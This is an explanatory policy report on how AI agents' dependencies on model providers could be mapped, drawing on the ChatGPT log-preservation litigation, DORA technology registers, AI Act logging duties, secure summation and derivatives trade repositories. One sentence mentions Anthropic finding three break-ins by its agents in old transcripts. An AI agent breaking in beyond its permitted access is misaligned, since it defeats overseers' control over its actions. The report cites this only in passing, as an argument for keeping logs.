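In a letter the next day, OpenAI (2025) objected that the order would make it disregard legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people, businesses and governments. Wang refused to change the order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that District Judge Sidney Stein also refused on 26 June. He thought it reasonable to infer that some users would delete conversations because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

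OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. The logs it had already saved remained accessible, and it still had to keep data from accounts that the Times had flagged (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*). OpenAI said in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that the Times was still demanding that it keep a specific set of data from April to September.

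### Twenty million conversations

The plaintiffs also wanted to read a sample of the conversations. They asked for 120 million logs and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million (Lee 2026, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*). In October 2025 OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Wang rejected this in November, and Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

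The parties disputed whether conversations with no trace of a news article were relevant. OpenAI's defence is fair use, a US doctrine that sometimes allows use of copyrighted work without permission, depending partly on how that use affects the market for the work. Wang reasoned that ordinary conversations could show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the plaintiffs' articles. A search for copied text would miss conversations in which ChatGPT gave a user the news in different words.

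Stein accepted that users had sincere privacy interests. He thought it was enough that the sample was a small part of tens of billions of logs, that OpenAI would remove identifying details, and that an existing court order restricted how the plaintiffs could use the evidence. He also noted that users had given OpenAI their conversations voluntarily, unlike people whose phones the authorities had tapped.

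These safeguards are weaker than Clio's in that the plaintiffs would get the text of 20 million conversations, while the three research groups in Anthropic's pilot saw none. Removing names may not hide a user's identity if the user has described their job, town and illness.

The parties have since disputed whether the evidence is complete. In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to sanction OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* summarises their claims that OpenAI deleted conversation logs and concealed for two years that it had tools to search them. O'Brien and Noveck (2026), in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, report that the plaintiffs relied partly on an OpenAI employee's testimony, which they said contradicted the company's earlier statements. Moreno (2026), in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, reports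 that OpenAI denied breaking the order or misrepresenting its abilities. One proposed penalty would stop OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations in its defence.

The court does not appear to have ruled on that request. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported on 2 November that the parties were also still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the case without a trial.

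### Logs as evidence

OpenAI collected the conversations at issue in the newspapers' copyright lawsuit for other purposes, and most of the people who wrote them have nothing to do with the case. Any company that keeps a log for one purpose risks having someone demand it for another. If a shop sued the deployer of a shopping agent, the shop could ask for records of the agent's visits to other shops. A court could consider those records relevant even if it limited who could read them.

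A promise to delete the log after 30 days gives only partial protection, because the 2025 order overrode such a schedule. Never storing the text is safer, and a dependency map mostly doesn't need it. A plaintiff could still demand a deployer's supplier names and call counts, but those records would reveal more about the deployer's business than about its users' lives.

However, Anthropic found its agents' three break-ins in old transcripts, and a company with only counts could not have done so.

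### Customers who allow no logs

Some business customers pay for zero-retention contracts, under which the provider processes each request without storing the text. The 2025 court order didn't cover these customers, and Tamkin and colleagues left them out of Clio's results. Banks and hospitals seem likely to want such terms, so the missing customers may be those whose failures would matter most.

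Under zero retention, a provider can still contribute to a dependency map, because its billing counts show that a customer depends on it and how heavily. The provider does not keep the text of each request, so it loses the list of tools sent with it.

Providers have a reason to resist these contracts, because they can't check text for misuse after discarding it. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic keeps data for 30 days from business customers who use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. OpenAI was testing an alternative in which the data can stay on the customer's systems, or with OpenAI under customer-controlled encryption keys. Software from OpenAI looks for patterns of misuse and sends OpenAI only a narrow safety signal. A similar arrangement could in principle send out a monthly list of tools, if the customer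 agreed.

Many customers might not agree, because the list could be commercially sensitive. Suppose a travel company's agent makes about 20 model calls per booking. A rival that learned the agent made 2 million calls last month could estimate 100,000 bookings, and could track the company's growth from month to month. A new entry in the agent's list of tools, such as a car-hire service, might reveal a product before its launch. Tamkin and colleagues say that competition also discourages providers from releasing usage data, because rivals could use it to learn about a provider's customers.

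### Adding up secret numbers

Banks also keep figures from one another that regulators would like to see combined. *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (Abbe, Khandani and Lo, 2012) proposes that banks use cryptography to compute totals without revealing their individual figures. Its simplest method, secure summation, would also work for adding up calls to a model provider.

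Suppose three firms, A, B and C, make 40, 25 and 10 million calls a month to provider P. They want to know the total without telling one another their own figures. They work in millions and agree on a number larger than any plausible total, here 1,000. Whenever a result falls below 0 or reaches 1,000, they add or subtract 1,000 until it is back in range.

Each firm then picks a random number from 0 to 999 for each of the others and sends it privately:

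| | To A | To B | To C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From A | | 310 | 725 |
| From B | 540 | | 86 |
| From C | 905 | 412 | |

Each firm takes its own figure, adds the random numbers it received, subtracts those it sent, and publishes the result:

| Firm | Own figure (secret) | Received | Sent | Published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40 | 540 + 905 | 310 + 725 | 450 |
| B | 25 | 310 + 412 | 540 + 86 | 121 |
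| C | 10 | 725 + 86 | 905 + 412 | 504 |

C's result was −496, which became 504 after adding 1,000. The published numbers add up to 1,075. Subtracting 1,000 leaves 75, which matches the correct total of 75 million. The random numbers cancel out because one firm adds each number and another subtracts it.

A can't recover B's figure, because it doesn't know the two numbers that B and C exchanged. It can subtract its own 40 million calls from the total and learn that B and C make 35 million between them. If A and B shared their figures, they could work out C's exactly, just as an attacker could in a group where everyone but the target is fake. With only two firms, each could work out the other's figure by subtracting its own from the total.

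No one can check the firms' figures either, and a firm might lie or miscount. Abbe and colleagues argue that firms have less reason to lie when their figures stay private, but would still keep inspections and penalties.

P already knows all three figures from its bills, so it would be easier to ask P for the total if it were willing to publish it. The method is more useful for figures that P doesn't know, such as how many of each firm's calls would fail if P went down, after allowing for the firm's fallback. If A had a complete fallback and the others had none, they would enter 0, 25 million and 10 million, and learn that 35 million of their 75 million calls were exposed. The firms could also run the method once for each provider to find out how concentrated their exposure was. Abbe and colleagues say it would be fast even with several thousand participants.

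The result would still be a total and not a graph. Suppose A and B are travel companies and C is a search company whose tool they both use. These two arrangements give the same answer:

| | Calls to P, first arrangement | Calls to P, second arrangement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40 million | 5 million |
| B | 25 million | 5 million |
| C | 10 million | 65 million |
| Total | 75 million | 75 million |

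In the first arrangement, A and B could avoid most of the damage from a failure at P by having a second model provider for their own agents. In the second, most of the calls come from the search tool, so a second provider would help much less, and A and B would need either a fallback at C or another search tool. A and B cannot tell from the total which arrangement they are in.

Firms also can't enter dependencies they don't know about. The deployer of each of the ten agents could enter 1 if it expected the agent to stop when P failed, and 0 otherwise. The three direct users without a fallback would enter 1. The two deployers that rely on the search tool would enter 0, because they don't know that it runs on P. The sum would be 3, although 5 agents would stop.

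## European registers of technology contracts and AI logging duties

A law can require firms to find out who supplies their suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which began to apply in January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts, including some of the subcontractors behind them. Supervisors collect these registers. The EU's AI Act requires logs of what certain AI systems do, but these stay with the firms.

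### What firms must log under the AI Act

The logging duty applies only to "high-risk" systems. Some are used in sensitive areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and the credit scoring of individuals. Others are safety parts of products covered by Annex I, such as lifts. The agent that booked the Lisbon trip would probably be in neither group, but a bank's agent that decides who gets a loan would be in the first.

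Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* explains that these records must help people notice when the system may have become dangerous or changed substantially, and help its provider and deployer monitor it in use. The Act lists specific fields only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. These systems must record, among other things, when each use began and ended and which database they searched.

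Other firms have to work out for themselves what to log. *Record-Keeping*, an appliedAI Institute guide for engineers, suggests that a log of each model output, with details of how it was produced, could serve all of Article 12's purposes. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are not enough where people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. The usual logs would still be useful for a dependency map, but Article 12 doesn't explicitly require logs to name outside suppliers.

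Articles 19 and 26 require a system's provider and its deployer to each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. The "provider" here is the company that developed the system or sells it under its own name. A bank that builds its own loan agent is both provider and deployer, and keeps the logs with the documents that financial law already requires. The company that supplies the underlying model probably has neither role for that agent, so these articles would not cover its records of the agent's calls to the model.

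An authority can ask a provider for its logs, but it has to know whom to ask. If model provider P failed and the authority wanted to know which loan agents had stopped, it would have to write to every firm that might use a loan agent.

Nobody has to keep these logs yet. They would have become compulsory in August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I systems, but an amendment in 2026 postponed both dates. *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

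### The register's fields

DORA's register is already in use. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024) lays it out as a set of linked tables. These are the fields that matter most for dependencies:

| Field | What the firm enters | What it adds to a map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provider | A standard code for the company and another for its ultimate parent | A name that every firm's register shares |
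| Function supported | The business activity, whether it is critical or important, and how quickly it must recover | How much a failure would matter |
| Level of reliance | One of four levels, from "not significant" to "full reliance" | A coarse estimate of exposure |
| Rank | 1 for the direct provider, 2 for its subcontractor and so on | Indirect links |
| Substitutability | One of four levels, plus whether the firm has an exit plan and has identified an alternative | Some evidence about fallbacks |
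| Annual cost | What the firm spent under the contract in the past year | A rough weight for the link |

The company codes solve much of the naming problem that Cen and colleagues had with their 15,406 strings. Most providers have a Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that companies use worldwide. Providers based in the EU may use a European code instead, so two banks could still enter the same supplier under different codes. In September 2025 the European Commission's *Corrigendum to Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2025) corrected the instructions for the column that identifies the type of code.

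An agent card covers only direct suppliers, but the rank field also covers some subcontractors. If a service supports a critical or important function, the firm must list every subcontractor whose disruption would impair the service's security or continuity. Suppose the two agents that use the search tool in the earlier example belonged to banks, and the tool supported a critical function at each. Both banks would have to list P at rank 2, which would raise the number of agents known to depend on P from six to eight. The search company might tell the banks about P to keep them as customers, since they are legally required to ask. If the tool supported only minor functions, the banks could leave P out.

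The answers about reliance and substitutability come closer to measuring exposure than anything in a call record, but they are the firms' own judgements. Each firm also defines some of the options itself, including the levels of substitutability, so a service rated "medium complexity" at one bank may be rated "highly complex" at another.

An exit plan sets out how a bank would leave a supplier, which might take months. A bank could truthfully report having one and still have no software that switches to another model when P stops responding. Naming the alternative provider is optional, so supervisors may be unable to check whether that provider shares a component with P.

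### A bank's agent in the register

Suppose a bank's agent assesses loan applications with a model that P hosts. P rents its machines from a cloud company. The agent also gets credit histories from a credit-report company, which uses P's model to summarise them. The bank's entry for its contract with P might contain the following:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Contract reference | C-17 |
| Provider | P's 20-character code |
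| Type of service | S19, software as a service |
| Function | F3, assessing loan applications |
| Critical or important | Yes |
| Time within which the function must recover | 4 hours |
| Level of reliance | Material: the function suffers significantly if an outage lasts more than a few minutes or hours |
| Substitutability | Medium complexity |
| Exit plan | Yes |
| Alternative provider identified | Yes |
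| Last audit of the provider | 9999-12-31, the code for "never" |

A supervisor reading this entry could not tell that it concerns an AI agent. The register has 19 types of service, and none is specific to AI. Another bank might enter the same contract as S18, platform as a service. A supervisor would have to search for the codes of known model providers to find contracts for AI models. The standard fields don't include the model's version or the number of agents, so the entry would look the same if the bank had fifty loan agents. A bank can choose to add such details for its own purposes.

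The separate table for subcontracting is more informative. C-18 is the bank's contract with the credit-report company.

| Contract | Provider | Rank | Who receives its service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C-17 | P | 1 | The bank |
| C-17 | Cloud company | 2 | P |
| C-18 | Credit-report company | 1 | The bank |
| C-18 | P | 2 | Credit-report company |
| C-18 | Cloud company | 3 | P |

(In the real template, the last column is blank at rank 1.) P appears under both contracts. If P failed, the agent could keep reasoning with a second model provider, but it still might not get the credit histories it uses.

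The table could look quite different if the bank obtained the same model another way. Large cloud companies run some other developers' models on their own machines. If the bank bought access from such a company, the cloud company would be at rank 1 and the model's developer might not appear, because an outage at the developer might not interrupt the service. A flaw in the model would still affect the bank. If the bank downloaded an open-weight model for free and ran it on its own computers, there might be no service contract to register.

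### What a contract list misses

Firms have to review their registers regularly and correct errors promptly, but supervisors collect them only once a year, and an agent can start using a new tool in seconds. More frequent filing would reveal the new tool sooner only if it came with a contract, because the registers record contracts.

Suppose the loan agent has a general tool for reading web pages, and starts looking up small businesses in a free public company directory. The bank has no contract with the directory, so even a perfectly up-to-date register would omit it. The bank also has a contract with a backup model provider, Q, that its agent hasn't yet needed. The register and the bank's own traces would then show these links:

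| Link | Register | Bank's traces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent to P | Yes | Yes |
| P to the cloud company | Yes | No |
| Agent to the credit-report company | Yes | Yes |
| Credit-report company to P | Yes, if the company discloses it | No |
| Agent to the company directory | No | Yes |
| Bank to Q, its unused backup | Yes | No |

The register contains five of the six links and the traces contain three, and together they cover all six. The traces also show how often the agent used each service, while the register's only indication of this is annual cost. If the bank reached its models through a gateway, several model providers might all appear at rank 2 in the register, even if one of them handled 95% of the calls.

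A bank could use its traces to check its register by listing every outside address its agents called in the past month, identifying the company that owned each one, and investigating any company without a contract. The bank would need a table that matches server addresses to company codes, which neither law provides. From December 2027 the loan agent's AI Act log could supply the addresses, provided the bank had chosen to record them. Supervisors could not do this check from the registers alone, and neither law requires firms to send them call records for it.

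### From the trial run to a list of critical providers

The registers cover a large part of European finance. According to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*, financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, or 0.18 per firm on average. This implies that DORA applies to roughly 19,000 firms. About 29% of the incidents began with failures at outside providers.

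The three European Supervisory Authorities, which coordinate the supervision of banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets, held a voluntary trial of the register in 2024. About one in eighteen of the firms now covered took part, 1,039 in all. The authorities reported that only 6.5% of the registers they analysed passed all 116 data-quality checks, but half of the rest failed fewer than five, so many seem to have needed only modest repairs. Checks like these mostly find blank fields and codes that don't match. A register could pass all 116 and still omit a subcontractor that a supplier never mentioned to the bank.

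Real filings followed in 2025. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the authorities used data from the registers to assess how critical each provider was. DORA requires them to consider how widely a provider's failure would disrupt financial services, how important its customers are, how far those customers rely on it for critical functions, and how hard the provider would be to replace. On 18 November 2025 the authorities named 19 companies, which are now under direct European oversight.

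Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes the critical technology providers listed by the European Supervisory Authorities as a mix of large cloud companies, data centres, network providers and financial technology specialists. They include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Deutsche Telekom, Oracle and SAP, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*.

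None of the 19 firms on the DORA list mainly develops AI models. CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* (2 December 2026) gives OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of absent firms. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said that AI companies were interested in joining the regime and would probably meet the criteria in future, but gave no timetable. Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank expected an AI firm to be on the list "sooner rather than later". DORA requires the authorities to update the list every year, but CNA still described it as the 19 firms named in 2025.

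The absence of OpenAI and Anthropic from the list is weak evidence that banks don't rely on their models. Some banks may buy those models through Microsoft, Amazon or Google and report only the cloud company. Others may not yet use them for anything they class as critical. Google is also a major model developer, and its cloud business is on the list, though probably because of the other services it hosts.

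The authorities have so far approached AI companies mainly through their customers. On 31 July 2026 they published a statement on the risks of advanced AI models. According to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA*, the statement sets expectations for financial firms and creates no new legal duties for AI providers, but providers should expect closer questions from those firms, including about subcontracting. P might then have to name the cloud company it uses to keep its bank customers, even if P never joined the list.

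*Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that the list includes some EU subsidiaries of US companies, but that supervisors' power over the cloud providers could still be limited. Staff at a subsidiary in Dublin might answer every question about its contracts while engineers in the US decide how the machines run.

### Cost, duplication and confidentiality

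The register can be expensive for a firm with thousands of contracts, especially when it has to ask suppliers about their own suppliers. To limit the cost, the Commission lets a group of related companies keep one register and requires firms to report subcontractors mainly when they support critical or important functions. The second measure probably saves more work, but it also leaves indirect links out of the register. Many experiments with AI agents would presumably start in functions that a bank does not consider critical, so the links behind those agents would enter the register only when the bank came to rely on the agents for something important.

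Firms can also object to reporting the same facts twice, since some already kept registers of outsourced work under older guidelines. The Commission replies that common templates should spare firms from reworking their data for each report. In September 2026 the European Banking Authority, one of the three authorities, issued guidelines on suppliers of non-technology services. Mondaq's *Beyond Outsourcing* reports that the guidelines encourage firms to align their register of these suppliers with their DORA register, and perhaps to combine the two. This could help with agents, because a service that an agent calls may not count as a technology service.

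Confidentiality problems are harder to solve by changing the templates. An attacker with the combined registers could see which few companies to disable to stop the most banks, and suppliers may regard the identities of their subcontractors as trade secrets. The registers contain much less personal data than an agent's logs, though a self-employed supplier may be listed under a passport number.

DORA binds supervisors to professional secrecy and has them publish only the names of the critical providers. That seems a reasonable balance for supervisors, but a bank choosing Q as its backup for P can't look up how many other banks plan to move to Q on the same day. If they all moved at once, Q might not have enough capacity.

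## Derivatives trade repositories after 2008

Since 2014, firms that trade derivatives in the EU have had stricter reporting duties than those under DORA. They must report each contract within one business day to a trade repository, a regulated database of derivatives. If both parties are in the EU, both must report it. Governments called for these databases after September 2008, when Lehman Brothers and AIG were failing and officials had to respond without knowing who would lose money if either company collapsed.

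### Who was exposed in September 2008

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a share price or a company's ability to pay its debts. Firms trade some derivatives on exchanges and others directly with each other ("over the counter").

A credit default swap is an over-the-counter derivative that works much like insurance. The buyer pays the seller a regular fee, and the seller pays the buyer if a named company defaults. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September 2008, firms that had sold protection on its debt had to pay. American Banker's *Auction Sets Lehman Credit Swap Payouts* reports that an auction valued the debt at 8.625 cents on the dollar, so sellers owed the other 91.375 cents, or about $9.1 million on a $10 million contract.

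Lehman was also a major dealer in these swaps. Abad, Aldasoro and colleagues (2016), in *Shedding light on dark markets*, explain that when such a dealer fails, firms that have contracts with it may not get paid, and firms that sold protection on it have to pay out. The insurer AIG had sold protection on Lehman. A bank that had bought protection from AIG knew what AIG might owe it, but not what AIG might owe everyone else, so it couldn't judge whether AIG would be able to pay.

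Totals for the whole market would not have helped much. The Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, surveys about 70 large dealers twice a year, but it collects only each dealer's totals, which don't show who owes money to whom. The US commission that investigated the crisis concluded that the Federal Reserve had lacked the information it needed to act.

### $400 billion feared, $5.2 billion paid

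In October 2008, Naked Capitalism's *DTCC Claims Lehman Credit Default Swap Worries Overblown* noted that press reports widely put the total protection sold on Lehman at over $400 billion. After the auction, a strategist at BNP Paribas told American Banker that sellers might have to pay more than $270 billion, but the actual sum was far smaller. DTCC, a company that processes trades and kept an electronic registry of credit default swaps, settled the Lehman contracts in its registry on 21 October, according to its statement in Finextra's *DTCC closes out Lehman bankruptcy*.

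| | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Protection on Lehman, as widely reported | Over $400 billion |
| Protection on Lehman in DTCC's registry | $72 billion |
| Payments due on those contracts at 91.375 cents on the dollar | About $66 billion |
| Payments left after netting | About $5.2 billion |

The figure fell from $400 billion to $72 billion because the registry's count replaced a rumour, although some contracts may have been outside the registry. The drop from $66 billion to $5.2 billion came from netting, which cancels debts that run in opposite directions.

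Suppose three banks have sold one another protection on Lehman, and that each contract pays out in full:

| Bank | Owes | Is owed | Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $100 million to B | $60 million by B | Owes $40 million |
| B | $60 million to A and $40 million to C | $100 million by A | Zero |
| C | Nothing | $40 million by B | Is owed $40 million |

The gross debts add up to $200 million, but in the end only $40 million moves from A, through B, to C. B's net position is zero, but if A can't pay, B still owes C $40 million and has nothing coming in to cover it. Net figures are a good guide to losses only if everyone pays. By October 2008 the US authorities had decided to support AIG. If they had let it fail, some firms with balanced books might have found themselves in B's position.

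The $5.2 billion also covers only protection on Lehman's own debt, not the contracts to which Lehman was a party. Firms had more than 300,000 credit default swap positions with Lehman in DTCC's registry alone. Fox Business' *Citi's Lehman Settlement Closes Door on 2008 Post-Mortem* cites an estimate by Lehman's restructuring adviser that the bankrupt company's estate lost at least $50 billion on terminated derivatives.

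One large group of Lehman's contracts caused much less trouble. LCH.Clearnet announced in *$9 trillion Lehman OTC interest rate swap default successfully resolved* (8 October 2008) that it had wound down 66,390 of Lehman's interest rate swaps. LCH.Clearnet is a clearing house, which becomes the other party to both sides of a trade, so it already had a complete list of the contracts Lehman had cleared through it.

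DTCC also had a list, a registry it had set up in November 2006, according to Finextra's *DTCC completes Lehman Brothers credit event processing*. So the records that eventually calmed the market existed before Lehman failed, and DTCC could probably have added them up weeks earlier. But the registry was private and covered only one kind of derivative.

### The duty to report

At their Pittsburgh summit in September 2009, G20 leaders committed to having firms report all over-the-counter derivatives to trade repositories. The US made this law in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the EU did so in the European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR) of 2012, which also covers derivatives traded on exchanges. Abad and colleagues note that by June 2016, reporting rules were in force in 19 of the 24 jurisdictions in the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates regulators.

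ESMA's *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026) explains how reporting works in the EU. (ESMA is the European securities regulator, one of the three authorities behind the DORA list.) Suppose a French bank and a Dutch pension fund agree a ten-year interest rate swap on a Monday:

1. Each sends a report to a trade repository by the end of Tuesday. Either can have another company send it, but remains legally responsible for it.
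2. The repository checks the report and rejects it if required details are missing or invalid.
3. The repositories look for the other party's report and compare the two.
4. The bank and the fund report again when they change or end the contract, and keep its current value up to date.
5. Each day the repositories send the authorities a list of new events and a list of all the contracts still open.

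If the pension fund were American, only the bank would have to report under EU law, but its report would name the fund.

An authority's access depends on its job. ESMA and the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the whole financial system, can see every contract. A national regulator sees the contracts of the firms and markets it supervises, and the EU's energy regulator sees only contracts on energy and emission allowances. Banks and funds can't look up one another's contracts.

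### Codes for the firm, the trade and the product

Three kinds of code let repositories combine reports from thousands of firms.

| Code | What it identifies | What goes wrong without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) | Each party to the contract | One firm appears under several names, and its contracts don't add up |
| Unique Trade Identifier (UTI) | The contract itself | Nobody can pair the two reports, so the contract may count twice |
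| Unique Product Identifier (UPI), or an ISIN for products that have one | The type of contract and what it is based on | Nobody can add up similar contracts |

Abad and colleagues used the LEI, which also appears in DORA's registers, to link the derivatives data to commercial company databases. The databases listed each firm's industry and ultimate owner, so the researchers could remove contracts between two parts of the same group.

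A missing product code can keep a large part of a market out of an analysis. In 2015 the reporting rules asked firms to identify the asset underlying each derivative by its ISIN, a code for individual securities. Many credit default swaps cover a whole index or basket of companies, which has no ISIN, so firms entered only "I" for index or "B" for basket. Abad and colleagues excluded these contracts partly for that reason, although they made up 48% of the value left in the data at that point. The Unique Product Identifier (UPI), which came into use in the EU in 2024, covers derivatives that have no ISIN.

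### Six repositories and two versions of each trade

At first, the two parties' reports of the same trade often failed to match. ESMA disclosed a matching rate of 40% only after a freedom of information request, according to FX Markets' *Data reveals Emir swaps report matching rates at 40%*. The magazine noted that the rate was higher than some had feared, but thought it called into question the value of making both parties report. Abad and colleagues found the second report useful because they could sometimes use the better report to correct the other. A second report also reveals errors that would go unnoticed in a single one.

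Having several repositories made the problem worse. The EU had six in 2016, and the number, content and structure of their daily files varied. The largest, run by DTCC, produced more than 40 files a day. Repositories did not yet have to supply a list of open contracts, and a regulator without one would have had to rebuild it from every event since 2014. The repositories' relative sizes were also uncertain. DTCC's share of the currency derivatives market averaged about 66% from January to August 2016 but was over 75% in July and August, mainly because a competitor had corrected its own figures sharply downwards.

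Abad and colleagues took DTCC's list of open interest rate derivatives for one day, 2 November 2015, and removed everything they couldn't use:

| Step | Records |
| --- | --- |
| Original list | 6,077,028 |
| Implausible amount, or no indication of which side the firm was on | −52,544 |
| No current value | −1,253,677 |
| Two reports of one contract disagreed | −157,956 |
| Second report of a contract already counted | −352,469 |
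| A party had no LEI | −194,216 |
| Left | 4,066,166 |

A third of the records were removed, and of these only the 352,469 extra copies had been there by design. The largest group removed, records with no current value, were mostly contracts that had ended but that firms still reported as open. A dependency map could contain the same kind of error if deployers added new suppliers promptly but forgot to remove old ones.

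Legal barriers also kept records separate. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, a foreign regulator that wanted data from a US repository first had to agree to cover certain legal costs if sharing the data led to a lawsuit. Some could not legally agree to this. Congress repealed the requirement in December 2015, more than seven years after Lehman's bankruptcy.

### Data quality since 2024

In 2024 the EU revised its reporting rules to require one standard format for all reports and add many more checks. At first repositories rejected about 20% of reports, but ESMA's *Webinar 2024 Report on quality and use of data presentation* (2025) puts the rate at between 1% and 2.5% by February 2025. Cappitech's *ESMA Annual Report Provides Anticipated Year One EMIR REFIT Stats* gives 1.4% for the period before the revision, so the new rules had not yet reduced rejections. Firms also had to convert about 12 million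 existing records, 36% of the total, to the new format. By February 2025 they had converted all but about 2% of them.

Among the records that repositories accepted, ESMA found steady improvement:

| Problem | Share of records, mid-2024 | Share of records, end of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No report from the other party | About 30% | 10–12% |
| The two parties report different numbers of open trades | About 30% | 10–12% |
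| Current value out of date | 25% | Under 5% |
| End date blank or abnormal | About 11% | About 2% |

By contrast, the share of records with no current value rose above 25% in the second quarter of 2025 before falling to about 10% by the end of the year. None of these figures is directly comparable with the early 40%, because a report can be paired with another and still disagree with it.

ESMA's slides for the *2025 Report on Quality and Use of Data* (2026) report an average of 35.6 million open positions in 2025, so 10% of records is about 3.5 million. The European Central Bank, which uses the data to look for threats to financial stability, still considers poor data quality a significant obstacle.

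The improvement took a lot of follow-up with individual firms. ESMA asked 18 national regulators to contact 86 firms about 228 reporting problems. A year later, the number of misreported contracts had at least halved for 149 of those problems. Fines probably contributed little, since regulators across the EU imposed only €90,000 in 2024 for breaches of these reporting rules.

Firms object to the cost of reporting, especially when several laws require overlapping information. In 2025 ESMA asked for views on letting firms report once for all of these laws, and said it would publish its conclusions in 2026.

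### The first maps

In the cleaned data, Abad and colleagues focused on 319,804 interest rate swaps of the most common type, which connected 5,969 firms. Excluding trades that went through a clearing house, fewer than 10% of the firms had more than five trading partners. Just under three quarters of the value was in contracts between banks, including 16 large dealers. Many small firms reached those dealers only through another intermediary, much as two of the ten agents in the earlier example reach model provider P only through the search tool.

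One clearing house handled about nine in ten of the cleared trades. It replaces each trade with two contracts, one with each party, and the reports did not record who had originally traded with whom. An AI gateway similarly hides the provider behind it.

The data also made it possible to separate volume from risk. Abad and colleagues calculated how much each group's swaps would gain or lose if interest rates rose by a hundredth of a percentage point:

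| Group | Total size of contracts | Effect of the rise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 large dealers | €15,919 billion | Loss of €21 million |
| Insurers and pension funds | €592 billion | Loss of €344 million |

The dealers had 27 times the volume of contracts but about a sixteenth of the sensitivity, because most of their contracts offset one another. Ranking these groups by volume would have put them in the wrong order.

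Regulators now use the data when markets are under stress. During the energy crisis of 2022–2023 some national regulators looked at it almost every day, and in 2023 they used it to check whether firms in their countries were exposed to troubled American banks.

### What the records showed about Archegos

Archegos Capital Management was an American family office, a company that invests one family's money. On 26 March 2021 it failed to pay several banks what it owed them on derivatives. The banks lost more than $10 billion, including $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse. ESMA's *Leverage and derivatives* (2022) examines what the EU's trade repositories had recorded.

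Archegos bet on share prices using total return swaps. It gave a bank a deposit, and the bank paid Archegos any rise in the price of certain shares, while Archegos paid the bank any fall. With a deposit of 20%, a client with €100 million can bet on €500 million of shares. Archegos made similar bets with several banks, and none knew how much it had bet with the others.

| Date | What the EU reports showed |
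| --- | --- |
| During 2020 | Archegos's total positions in these swaps rose by about 180% |
| Mid-January to mid-March 2021 | They rose by about 365% at the banks still reporting |
| 26 February | Five stocks accounted for 80% of its bets on rising prices |
| 17 March | Its bet on one stock was 35 times as large as in August 2020 |
| 26 March | Archegos defaulted |

ESMA concludes that there were warning signs two months before the collapse. It doesn't say whether any regulator noticed them at the time.

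### Why nobody acted on them

The records on Archegos were incomplete. It had done most of its reported trading through British banks, which stopped reporting to the EU at the end of 2020 because of Brexit. Anyone following its total positions in the EU data would have seen them drop in January 2021, just before their steepest rise. A regulator would have needed records from the EU, Britain and the United States to see the whole position, but American rules for reporting this kind of swap took effect only in November 2021.

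Unlike a regulator in February 2021, ESMA also knew which company to look for. About 184,000 parties reported derivatives in the EU in 2025. If 1% of them more than quadrupled their positions in some two-month period, as Archegos did, a simple alert for such growth would flag about 1,840 parties, most of them presumably harmless. A better alert would also check for large positions in a few stocks, but such an alert is easier to design after seeing what went wrong.

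Even a regulator that spotted Archegos might have struggled to decide who should act. Family offices are exempt from many of the reports required of hedge funds. The banks had the most direct power to reduce the danger, because they could have demanded larger deposits. But *Emir data may have exposed Archegos, but not in real time* (2022) points out that only supervisors could see the reports on individual firms. Risk officers quoted in the article doubted that the data would prevent a repeat. ESMA notes that even an extra deposit for concentrated bets might have been too small unless each bank knew about Archegos's similar positions elsewhere.

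Showing the banks every report would have revealed their clients' strategies to competitors. A regulator could instead have told each bank only the total its client had bet across all the banks. The banks could also have computed that total without a regulator, using secure summation, but only if they had thought to ask about that client.

### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

A derivative contract has two named parties and a stated value, and the law specifies who must report it. But calls between agents and their suppliers usually lack a standard public name for each party, and nobody has a general duty to report them.

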